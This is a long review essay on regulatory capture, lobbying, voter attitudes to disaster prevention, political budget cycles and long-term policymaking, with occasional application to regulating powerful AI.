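*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how the AI industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which issues governments discuss. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and seven mentioned companies' social standing. These counts show what experts worry about, which may differ from how much each kind of influence changes policy.

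### Why technical industries may be especially exposed

Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few writers have examined the problem in detail. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on Metcalf to identify three features that put such an industry at risk of capture: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

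These features reinforce one another. An agency that learns how one generation of AI models works may have to start again with the next. It also has to compete for specialists with companies that pay much more. Dickinson adds that hiring experts would solve only part of the problem, because only the companies have much of the information a regulator needs, such as how customers use a product.

Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a campaign to put strong privacy rules to a popular vote. Legislators rushed through their own law to prevent the vote, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The law had vague definitions and exceptions that suited large technology companies, which could also afford to comply more easily than small ones.

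Dickinson's own example doesn't support a conclusion as strong as his, that the real choice is between leaving the law as it is and accepting "whatever Google might wish the law to be." He accepts that the act meaningfully expanded users' rights and prompted other places to consider similar laws. The companies weakened the act, but they would probably have preferred no law at all. It passed because one rich man was willing to pay a cost that millions of Californians would not share.

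### Who can lobby before the future arrives?

Lobbying favours the present because only people and companies that already exist can do it. Suppose a rule would eliminate 50,000 jobs in an old industry now and help a new one create 200,000 jobs in 15 years. The old industry's workers know their jobs are at risk and can fill a town hall next week. Most of the people who would get the new jobs are alive but don't know they would get them, and some of their future employers don't exist yet. R Street also points out that established companies have already paid the cost of organising, while entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market have little say.

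Future victims also struggle to organise. If an AI system causes a disaster in 2040, many of its victims will be people who could write to a legislator today, but they don't know they will be victims, so they have no more reason to write than anyone else. After the disaster, the survivors and bereaved will have a large personal stake and a common cause, so organising will be much easier. Politicians therefore hear more from the victims of past accidents than from people whom a new precaution would save.

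Even companies that plan decades ahead may want protection from later competitors. Callander suggests that the first AI companies could lobby for standards that favour their technical approach. Callander also suggests that waiting to learn what rules are needed gives the industry time to become too powerful to regulate.

A policy can also create its own lobby. Andrei Shleifer, in another essay in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, describes research on American firefighters. Between 1987 and 2017, the number of fires fell by 43 percent while the number of firefighters rose by 54 percent. Fire crews began answering medical calls, which Shleifer thinks saves few if any lives, and their unions now defend this practice. The same process could protect a good long-term policy. If a law required independent safety tests for AI models, the testing companies would soon have jobs and contracts to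 defend, and they could lobby on behalf of people who will benefit much later.

### Does competition protect the public?

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, argued in 1983 that competition between pressure groups limits waste. A wasteful policy costs the losers more than it gives the winners. As the waste grows, the losers have more reason to oppose the policy and the winners gain less by defending it. Groups that want money from the public should therefore tend to get it in the least wasteful way available.

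Stigler's oil quotas are hard to reconcile with Becker's argument, because the industry obtained a policy that cost consumers twice as much as a cash payment it would have valued equally. The argument also depends on losers being able to respond to a larger loss. If the safety rule were worth $20 to each citizen instead of $10, the public's total stake would double, but a letter would still be worth almost nothing to its writer. People who have not yet been born can't apply any pressure, however large the waste.

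Donald Wittman replied in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* that the public doesn't need to organise if politicians do it for them. A candidate looking for votes has a reason to find bad bargains and promise to end them. Repealing one rule that costs each voter $10 may not win an election, but repealing 50 such rules would save each voter $500. A politician could even pay the five firms their full $1 billion, at a cost of $5 per citizen, which would leave the firms no worse off and the citizens better off. Stigler had anticipated part of this argument. He thought that a representative who opposed every industry's favours would make ten powerful enemies, and that the scattered opponents of oil quotas, farm subsidies and other favours would not form a lasting coalition.

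Peltzman's account of lorry regulation partly supports each of them. In 1971 he served on a government committee that wanted to let railways and lorries compete more freely. The haulage companies and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railways and the businesses that shipped goods, which stood to gain, hardly lobbied at all. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee to drop the plan because it frightened members of Congress. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within about five years Congress had enacted everything in the committee's plan.

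By then the lobby that had frightened Congress had largely fallen apart. Peltzman attributes Ford's change of mind to inflation, which had made lower prices politically valuable, and to the billions the government was losing on a bankrupt railway. Political competition eventually exposed a bad bargain, but only after its costs had become too large to ignore. That is less reassuring for a danger whose harm would stay hidden until it was too late.

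### How often does capture really happen?

A rule can help large companies even if they did nothing to arrange it, so people who infer capture from the result, as they often do, can be mistaken. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the American drug regulator, shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest agency has seen 30 products from an old company and none from a new one. It may reasonably approve the old company's next product faster because it has more evidence about that company's reliability.

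Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for stricter proof. They say someone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended and caused the move. Wallach, reviewing the book, notes the editors' view that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to establish the cause. A company that influences officials quietly may leave too little evidence to meet this standard, so some real capture will go unproved.

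In one chapter of the book, Christopher Carrigan argues that the offshore drilling agency's poor oversight owed much to politicians, who wanted more domestic oil and the revenue it brought. If so, stricter rules on gifts would not have fixed the main problem, since the agency was doing what elected governments had asked of it.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still better than none. The official who set the safety rule at a fifth of its full strictness was weakly captured. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is much rarer. If they are right, evidence of industry influence is usually a reason to repair a regulator rather than abolish it.

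Some American states have addressed Olson's problem directly by paying representatives to argue for consumers in insurance regulation, as Daniel Schwarcz describes in his chapter. Texas, for example, has a public office that does this. A few salaried experts can read the technical filings that millions of policyholders would never open. But they need secure funding, because the insurers they oppose can lobby to cut their budget.

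### When the public has won

Organised industries sometimes lose. Sunstein recalls a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new American cars, which carmakers strenuously opposed and which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. The law behind it was named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old whose father had accidentally reversed over him. Carpenter points out that established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, even though the laws would make it harder for new rivals to enter the market. Congress passed the first after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, and the second after thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad. In all three cases, identifiable victims gave the public a reason to pay attention.

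Leaded petrol took much longer. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run better, which spread a poison that damages children's brains. The companies' first serious defeat in the United States came largely because of smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited exhaust fumes, and carmakers planned to meet the limits with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the powerful car industry now needed the petrol industry to supply unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered cuts in the lead content of petrol in 1973, and the lead additive maker Ethyl sued and eventually lost.

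Blood tests then strengthened the case by showing that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in petrol. In 1985 the agency ordered a further cut of about 90 percent in the lead allowed in leaded petrol, after estimating that the benefits would far exceed the costs. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles from 1996.

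Regulation of CFCs, the refrigeration gases that damage the ozone layer, followed a similar course over a shorter period. After two chemists published a warning in 1974, the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but producers resisted wider limits. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following year DuPont, the largest producer, supported an international limit. It was developing substitutes, and a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it into a phase-out.

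With both leaded petrol and CFCs, scientists could measure the damage, companies could make a substitute at a tolerable cost, and a government agency or treaty could bind all the producers. The public also had help from firms whose interests had changed, so it did not have to out-organise a united industry. Carmakers needed unleaded petrol, and DuPont could expect to sell replacements for CFCs.

Supporters of a rule for powerful AI might find similar allies among insurers, or among companies that don't develop the models but would suffer from an AI disaster. The danger would be harder to measure, because a rare catastrophe may be preceded by nothing like the changes in blood lead and atmospheric ozone that laboratories could track while there was still time to act. Even though doctors could measure lead in blood, American companies sold leaded petrol for about 50 years before the government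 began to reduce it.

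## Do voters really punish politicians who prepare for the future?

A mayor has little reason to repair storm drains if neglecting them probably won't cause trouble before the next election, but that doesn't show that voters would object to the repairs. Natural disasters are a good test of what voters reward because governments spend money both on preparing for them and on relief afterward.

### Votes for relief, none for preparation

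The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Healy and Malhotra matched federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, which came after a disaster and included payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, which paid in advance for flood control, earthquake planning, firefighter training and similar work. For each election, they added up the spending per person over the previous three years.

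A county on the Gulf of Mexico gets more relief than one in Vermont, and it also votes differently for many other reasons. Healy and Malhotra therefore used county fixed effects, which compare each county with itself at other elections, and year fixed effects, which remove anything that affected the whole country at once, such as a recession. After also adjusting for disaster damage and the previous vote, they tested whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that had received more money than usual.

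Relief spending won the party votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised its share of the county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and doubling a fairly large sum raised it by about 0.3 points. At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative, but the margin of error included a small gain. Voters did not reward preparation, but there is no clear sign that they punished it.

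Federal spending followed the votes, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Yet preparedness seems to have saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. The estimate rose to about $15 per dollar once they counted the savings in later years and allowed for interest and wear.

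The $15 figure, which other writers often repeat, is less precise than it looks. The usual margin of error around the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar will save less if governments build the most urgent defences first. Still, even $1.60 is more than the dollar spent.

Gratitude also may not explain all of the relief effect. Counties where the president's party had done one point better at the previous election received 1.8 percent more relief. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for this, but presidents might also have sent money to counties where their party was gaining support for reasons the data did not capture.

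### Five explanations, one of them short-sightedness

Suppose a president pays for a flood wall in one county and sends cheques to flood victims in another. Healy and Malhotra offer five reasons why the cheques might win more votes:

- Each cheque belongs to one household, while everybody shares the wall.
- Few people notice the wall, since reporters cover rescues more than construction.
- The next flood may come after the president has left office, so someone else gets the credit.
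- Even people who watch the wall hold back a flood cannot see how bad the flood would have been without it.
- Voters care more about money today than about safety later.

Only the last of these five requires voters to undervalue the future, although delay plays a part in the third.

Healy and Malhotra tested several of these explanations. If voters cared mainly about recent benefits, spending in the year before an election should have had a different effect from spending earlier in the term, but the effects were similar. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, suggest that a two-year difference may be too short to reveal this preference. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than others, which makes confusion about whom to credit a less likely explanation. Large projects earned no more votes than small ones, but the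 study had no measure of news coverage, so it could not show whether voters had heard of any of the projects.

The first explanation fit the evidence best. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared purposes such as clearing debris. But the second explanation fits this result almost as well, because people notice a cheque in the post. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward, say, a grant to raise their own house above flood level.

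Healy and Malhotra nevertheless call voters myopic, meaning that they are unwilling to spend on preparing for disasters. Election results can't establish this, because a county's vote shows only what people rewarded, and people can want preparation without knowing who provided it.

### Sharks, rain and the last year of a term

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels have a lower opinion of voters, arguing in a 2004 paper and in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters punish incumbents for events no politician controls. They estimated that Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties after sharks killed four people in the state in the summer of 1916. They also calculated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

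Later research has cast doubt on the shark result. In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall compared data on fatal shark attacks with presidential election results across more than a century and reported little systematic evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. They also found that the New Jersey estimate depended on choices such as which counties to include. Achen and Bartels defended their analysis in a reply.

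Even if incumbents do lose votes after bad weather, voters need not be irrational. Ashworth and colleagues argue that disasters give voters new information, which can explain the losses. For example, if 70 percent of mayors maintain their town's flood pumps, and voters can't tell which ones do until it floods, voters will re-elect everyone in dry years, since a challenger would probably be no better. In a flood year they see whether the pumps work and dismiss the 30 percent who neglected them. Mayors then lose votes on average after floods, though nobody blames them for the rain. Floods and droughts do test a government, but it is hard to see what a shark attack could reveal about a president.

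This difference affects whether voters encourage prevention. If they punish a mayor for flooded houses, they give the mayor a reason to maintain the pumps, even if they never think about the pumps. They give no such reason if they punish the mayor for the storm itself, however well the town came through it.

Voters seem to judge presidents by economic growth in the election year and largely ignore the earlier years. Andrew Healy, who co-wrote the disaster study, later investigated why with Gabriel Lenz. In surveys and experiments published in 2014, they found that people intended to judge the whole term but relied on the final year because it was easier to recall or look up. When the researchers gave them a figure for growth over the whole term, the extra weight on the last year disappeared.

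This changes what we can infer about voters from Nordhaus's pre-election boom. Publishing the total for the whole term might help if voters use the last year as a convenient substitute for it, but not if they forget the early years because they are impatient. However, an experiment that gives people the right number is an easier case than a campaign, where each party picks the figures that suit it.

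### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that voters care about prevention. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent put preventing disasters ahead of relief, 20 percent put relief first, and the rest chose neither. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

People often approve of a sensible-sounding idea they have never thought about, so Gilens and colleagues checked whether respondents already had prevention in mind. Before mentioning it, they asked respondents to write down whatever came to mind about disaster spending. Thirty percent brought up prevention and 33 percent relief. Later, after respondents had considered reasons to favour each kind of spending, prevention still led by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. In Gailmard and Patty's model,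 voters punish prevention because the money might be misspent, but respondents rated that risk as only a middling reason to prefer relief.

They also asked people to judge imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, while others had kept spending low to avoid both. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

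The respondents came from a quota-based, weighted online panel rather than a random sample, and the first survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. Support for spending more on prevention was 6.6 points lower in 2023, but people still ranked it above relief.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) found less enthusiasm when they asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave preparedness about $48 million. Bechtel and Mannino read this as public reluctance, while Gilens and colleagues read it as support. The second reading seems better because the federal government had been spending about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness, so following the median respondent would have given preparedness a much larger share.

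People who said that floods, storms or other disasters had affected them were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else, and neither were people in counties with more recorded damage or injuries. This casts some doubt on the common hope that the public will learn from experience.

Information had more effect. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those respondents allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than respondents who weren't told this, who allocated $44 million on average. In a second experiment, support for a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million was about five points higher on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million. Both effects are in a sensible direction, but they are small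 given such large differences in value.

### Impatience or distrust?

Floods can come any year, but some investments take decades to pay off. The Social Security experiment pointed to distrust more than impatience. An early report on it, *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008), shows how strong that evidence is.

The early report covers 1,067 respondents. Among those who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money, willingness to pay for the reform was about 18 points lower on a 100-point scale when the benefit was 40 years away instead of five. The others showed no detectable response to the delay, even though most of them thought the government wastes "some" tax money. Only 19 people in the whole sample said it doesn't waste very much.

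This pattern emerged only after Jacobs and Matthews narrowed their analysis. It was clearest for one of three questions about trust, one of three questions about support, and respondents who had read no reassurance that the plan would work. The pattern did not appear with the standard measure, which combines all three trust questions. Researchers who try many combinations will sometimes find a pattern by chance. The 2012 article, which added a second round of interviews, reached the same conclusion, so chance is a less likely explanation than if there were only the early report. But researchers can't assign people to trust the government, and people who trust it may differ from those who don't in other ways.

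Later experiments avoided this problem by varying the institution instead of relying on people's existing trust. In *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods*, Jacobs and Matthews (2015) asked Americans about raising the petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the money than if Congress would. Among conservatives, support doubled when local governments replaced Congress. The tax and the repairs were the same in each case, so much of the opposition must have come from doubt about whether the repairs would happen.

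Putting the tax revenue in a dedicated trust fund also raised support, but giving the budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little. People who distrust politicians do not necessarily trust experts, so moving decisions away from elections may not make the public more willing to pay.

Impatience may still play some part. Bechtel and Mannino found that the most patient respondents gave about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient, and were six or seven points more favourable to the dam. But *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard questions about patience tend to mix up attitudes to delay with attitudes to risk. Someone who chooses $100 today over $120 next year may be impatient, or may doubt that the $120 will arrive. Bechtel and Mannino measured willingness to take risks separately, which helps, but a general question about risk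 may miss doubts about politicians.

### Wanting prevention without rewarding it

Healy and Malhotra's results and those of Gilens and colleagues can both be right if voters seldom learn what a government has done to prevent disasters. Suppose that hearing about a governor's prevention spending makes a voter ten percentage points more likely to support the governor, while hearing about relief adds three points. If 2 percent of voters hear about the prevention and 60 percent hear about the relief, prevention adds 0.2 points to the governor's vote share and relief adds 1.8. The governor gains nine times as many votes from relief, even though voters respond more strongly to prevention when they hear about it.

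The researchers told every survey respondent what each imaginary governor had done. Real voters have to find this out from the news, and coverage of disasters concentrates on the immediate damage.

Voters may reward prevention when it is easier to see. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and residents. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those places than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways they could not measure. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. People there credited the programme with limiting the damage.

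Politicians may also keep prevention hidden because they misjudge the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed American state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they responded less to attentive voters' views on preparedness than on relief. According to a summary of the study by the 2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

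The belief that voters won't reward preparation can sustain itself. A legislator who expects no thanks for a flood wall has little reason to publicize it. Voters then don't hear about the wall, the legislator gains nothing at the election, and the belief looks correct. Election results alone can't show whether voters would have rewarded the legislator if they had known about the wall.

Legislators could also be right about the voters who matter to them, since people who mildly favour a higher levee are less likely to contact them than flood victims are. In that case, Olson's argument explains the neglect of prevention better than short-sightedness does.

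Some precautions do seem to lose politicians votes. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, by Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, found that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their district, and that this change was associated with losses at later elections. Most of those who changed held safe seats. Environmental rules raise costs for particular industries and divide the parties far more than levees do, so the penalty may have come from organised opponents or partisan voters rather than from a general dislike of prevention. This is a worrying precedent for AI safety rules, which would also impose costs on a few companies.

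### Do survey answers predict votes?

Survey respondents don't have to pay the hypothetical taxes they support, so Gilens and colleagues looked for cases where Americans had actually voted on prevention. They found 12 statewide ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and nine of the 11 passed (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all such proposals over a similar period.

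There were only 11 measures, so one more defeat would have brought the passage rate below the average. Legislatures also choose what to put on the ballot and when, and some of these votes followed a disaster. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the public refuses to pay for prevention, since the measures cost as much as $6 billion.

Only one of the 12 had a statewide poll to compare with the result. In 2006, Californians voted on borrowing $4.1 billion, mostly to strengthen levees and other flood defences. About two weeks beforehand, 60 percent of likely voters with an opinion said they would vote for it, and 64 percent of voters did. One accurate poll proves little about surveys in general, and a poll about a specific measure two weeks before the vote is more likely to match how people vote than a general question about prevention.

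A ballot measure also covers a single issue, whereas someone choosing a governor has to weigh flood defences against taxes, schools, abortion and party loyalty. A voter could sincerely favour prevention, vote for every levee on the ballot, and still never choose a governor because of one. Surveys and referendums are therefore better evidence of whether a government can safely spend money on prevention than of whether doing so will help it win.

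That may be enough for politicians who already want to act. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says that a voter backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain that it will prevent terrible losses. Support from both parties is hard to get, because an opposition party can deny it just by objecting.

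### A disaster that has never happened

All this evidence concerns dangers that people already know. Anderson and colleagues found that information about past losses can increase support for preparedness without difficult forecasts, and Bechtel and Mannino used the cost of a real hurricane to show what preparation could save. A government asking people to pay for protection against an unprecedented AI disaster could not point to losses from an earlier one.

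A disaster elsewhere can help persuade voters to pay for prevention at home. In January 2005, California's water department published a warning about the state's flood defences, and experts described the Central Valley's levees as a "ticking time bomb." Large-scale action followed only after Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The 2006 measure then won 67 percent of the vote in Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly from most of the work. Similarly, a limited AI accident might win support for precautions against a much larger one, if people saw the resemblance.

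Such attention may not last. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called hurricane protection the top concern. The questions were not identical, but the drop is very large for a city that had flooded three years earlier.

Voters would also struggle to judge a government by results. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and good precautions would halve it. The chance of getting through a four-year term without a catastrophe would be 96 percent under a careless government and 98 percent under a careful one. Voters would almost certainly see no catastrophe in either case, but they would see the cost of any precautions. They can judge protection against ordinary floods more easily, because they see whether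 a levee holds each time the river rises.

To reward a careful government, voters would have to judge its precautions, perhaps from published safety tests or from inspectors they trust. Even if polls show that most people want powerful AI made safer, a politician who acts on those polls will gain votes only if people learn who acted and believe it helped.

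## Are elected governments more short-sighted than autocracies and companies?

Taking decisions away from elected governments would not necessarily make those decisions more far-sighted, because an autocrat may fear a coup next year and a company's managers may worry about the next quarter's profits. It would do so only if autocrats and companies neglect the future less in practice than elected governments do.

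### Do governments spend more before elections?

Nordhaus's theory of pre-election booms led economists to look for short-sightedness in government budgets. They expected a government seeking votes to spend more or tax less as an election approaches and borrow to cover the difference, a pattern called a political budget cycle. Findings from individual studies conflict on whether this pattern exists, so some researchers have used meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies.

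In 2016, the political scientist Andrew Philips combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies on elections and government budgets. He converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely elections and a budget figure move together after adjusting for other influences. The average was about 0.05 for spending, −0.05 for revenue and −0.11 for the budget balance. Squaring these averages shows that elections account for about 0.25 percent of the remaining variation in spending and 1.2 percent in the balance.

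Even these small averages could be too high if researchers mostly publish results that show an effect. Suppose elections had no influence on budgets and 100 teams studied the question. About five would find a statistically significant effect by chance, and if only those five published, all the published evidence would point to an effect that doesn't exist.

Meta-analysts can detect this kind of selection because an imprecise study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. If authors and journals favour significant results, the least precise studies will report the largest effects. Cazals and Mandon (2015), in *Political Budget Cycles*, fitted this equation to 1,331 estimates:

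r = β₀ + β₁ × SE

Here r is the partial correlation and SE is its standard error, a measure of imprecision. β₀ is the effect expected from a perfectly precise study. Cazals and Mandon estimate that β₀ is about 0.024 and β₁ is about 0.66, so a study with a standard error of 0.05 would typically report an effect of 0.057, more than twice the corrected effect of 0.024.

That was a draft, and the published version was more sceptical. Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, used 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found "little, if any, systematic evidence" that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers report their results selectively. Philips also found publication bias, but still found a budget cycle after correcting for it.

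The disagreement may be partly due to the samples. Philips included single-country studies and local elections, where spending tended to rise more before elections, while Mandon and Cazals focused on national leaders. In *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies*, de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023) read both meta-analyses as showing cycles that are real but economically small. That describes Philips's results well but seems to overstate the findings in the published version of Mandon and Cazals's paper.

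Recent estimates in money terms are also modest. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) studied 173 economies from 1990 to 2020 and found that deficits were 0.3 percent of GDP higher in election years than in other years. Election-year deficits were also 0.4 percent of GDP higher than had been forecast a year earlier.

The effect looks larger in poorer countries. De Haan and colleagues studied 104 emerging and developing economies from 1993 to 2022 and found that the primary deficit (the deficit excluding interest payments) rose by 0.6 percent of GDP around elections. Spending rose by 0.5 percent of GDP, partly on public employees' pay, and revenue from indirect taxes such as sales taxes fell by 0.3 percent.

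The deficit did not narrow again in the year after the election. If every election widened it by 0.6 points and nothing else changed, five elections would add 3 points. Most of the extra spending did disappear, but about half of the reduction came from cuts to public investment. Voters may therefore get higher public wages before an election and fewer roads after it, which would do more long-term harm than the extra borrowing alone. *The political budget cycles in emerging and developing countries*, which covers 91 countries, also found that spending falls in the year after an election.

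Inexperienced voters might be easier to impress. In *Political budget cycles in new versus established democracies*, Brender and Drazen (2005) found that the deficit cycle in their large sample of countries disappeared when they removed new democracies. But De Haan and colleagues detected no difference between a new democracy's first four elections and its later ones.

Established democracies also seem to raise spending before elections. *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27* (Afonso, Alves and Leal, 2026) used quarterly figures from 2000 to 2024 and found that European governments spent more before regular elections but not before early ones. This makes sense if governments plan the spending, since an early election leaves them less time. Public investment began to rise even before the election year. A government that finishes a railway before an election is not obviously neglecting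 the future, though it may have chosen the project because it would be finished in time.

It is unclear whether spending more before elections helps incumbents. Klomp and de Haan, in *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, found that it only slightly raised support for governing parties. Cazals and Mandon cite studies from the United States, Israel and Colombia in which incumbents who spent more before elections were less likely to win.

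Budget cycles are a narrow test of short-sightedness. A government could keep spending steady through every election and still let its pension system run out of money over 30 years.

### Climate laws and the electoral calendar

Climate policy is a better test, because most of its benefits arrive long after the politicians who adopt it have left office. Ogami reviews several studies of whether governments avoid such policies as elections approach. One, by Fankhauser and colleagues (2015), found that democracies pass more climate laws on average than other states, but significantly fewer in election years. A study of 125 countries found that ruling parties produce fewer environmental laws in the year before a legislative election.

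These results fit the idea that politicians postpone costly laws until after elections. But parliaments that break up for a campaign may pass fewer laws of every kind, so a fair test would compare climate laws with other legislation. Moving a law from an election year to the next also delays it by only a year, and the number of laws passed doesn't measure how much they achieve. Another study in Ogami's review found that election years had no significant influence on carbon dioxide emissions in OECD countries, while a third found that the share of renewable energy grew more slowly in election years.

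Elections can also lead politicians to give more weight to the long term. McAlexander and Urpelainen (2020) found that members of the US House of Representatives from both parties were more likely to support environmental bills before an election. Members who received large contributions from the oil and gas industry tended to vote against these bills at other times, but moved towards the public's position as the election approached. Elections seem to have weakened the influence of an organised interest here, although voting for a bill that is bound to fail does not harm a politician's donors.

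The Canadian bridge experiment found no effect from an approaching election. Together, these studies do not support a general rule that politicians avoid long-term policy when an election is near.

The type of investment seems to matter more than how close an election is. Jacques found in 2021 that when OECD governments cut their deficits, they reduced the share of spending that went to infrastructure and research, while education and childcare held up better. Jacques argues that parents and students benefit fairly soon, so cutting those programmes would lose more votes. If so, a government short of money will tend to protect the investments that bring benefits soonest, even when no election is near.

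### Safe seats and shared power

Some elected governments invest more than others, perhaps partly because they are politically safer. A party that loses three points over a pension reform can still win if it was 12 points ahead, but not if it was only two points ahead. In a 2011 study of pension reforms in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States, Jacobs found that governments made costly long-term changes only when they were electorally safe. Ogami also cites Finnegan's finding that, in rich democracies, weaker electoral competition went with higher petrol taxes and more investment in climate policy.

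Close races can have the opposite effect. House Republicans who had won their last election narrowly were more likely to vote for environmental bills at election time. In another experiment that Ogami reviews, researchers told American local politicians about news coverage of infrastructure failures. This made them more willing to raise fees for repairs, but only if they had faced an opponent at their last election.

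These findings are compatible if a secure majority helps governments pass policies that voters dislike, and electoral competition helps them pass policies that voters want. Few drivers want to pay more for petrol, so a government needs a comfortable lead before it raises the tax. When the public favours environmental protection, or has just read about a burst water main, a politician who might lose the next election has more reason to act than a secure one. Rules for AI could fall into either group, since voters might welcome a safety test for new models but resent losing a service they use every day.

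Power sharing gives politicians a different kind of security. Where coalition and minority governments are common, a party that leaves office may soon return as another party's partner, or may hold enough seats to block changes it dislikes. The political scientist Johannes Lindvall argued in 2017 that such parties can accept short-term costs more readily because they have less reason to fear that a successor will undo the policy. In the earlier example of a policy that costs 100 and yields 300 in year 8, a party that does not discount the benefit needs only a one in three chance of protecting the policy until then to break even.

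Some evidence supports this, including the Swedish study of local politicians who thought a reversal was unlikely. That study, by Cronert and colleagues (2023), also found that politicians saw less conflict between investing and winning votes when they felt electorally safe. Jacques found that parties in countries with power-sharing institutions gave investment more space in their manifestos. Coalitions may also restrain pre-election spending, since Afonso and colleagues found that coalition governments cut some kinds of spending during election periods.

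Some governments also share power with employers and trade unions by bargaining with them regularly over policy. Finnegan found that rich democracies that do this adopt stricter climate policies, perhaps because bargaining lets a government compensate those who lose. Germany brought the affected groups into a commission, which agreed to end coal use by 2038 in return for large payments to coal regions and companies. Many climate campaigners thought 2038 was far too late. Sharing power may make a policy last longer but also weaken it, because groups that can demand compensation can also demand delay.

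None of these studies could randomly assign safe seats or coalitions to countries. Countries that share power also tend to differ from others in wealth, trust and many other ways, and some of those differences may explain why they plan further ahead.

### The ruler who expects to stay

An autocrat who never faces voters might seem better able to wait for results. Mancur Olson gave this idea its best-known form in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson imagined roving bandits who rob one village after another and take everything they can carry, because the next gang will take anything they leave. Villagers who expect to lose whatever they produce soon stop producing more than they need.

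Suppose one bandit chief drives off the others and settles down. Even a chief who cares about no one now does better by taking a regular share of each harvest as a tax and leaving the villagers a reason to work. Olson's "stationary bandit" also has a reason to pay for irrigation and keep order, since a richer village yields more tax.

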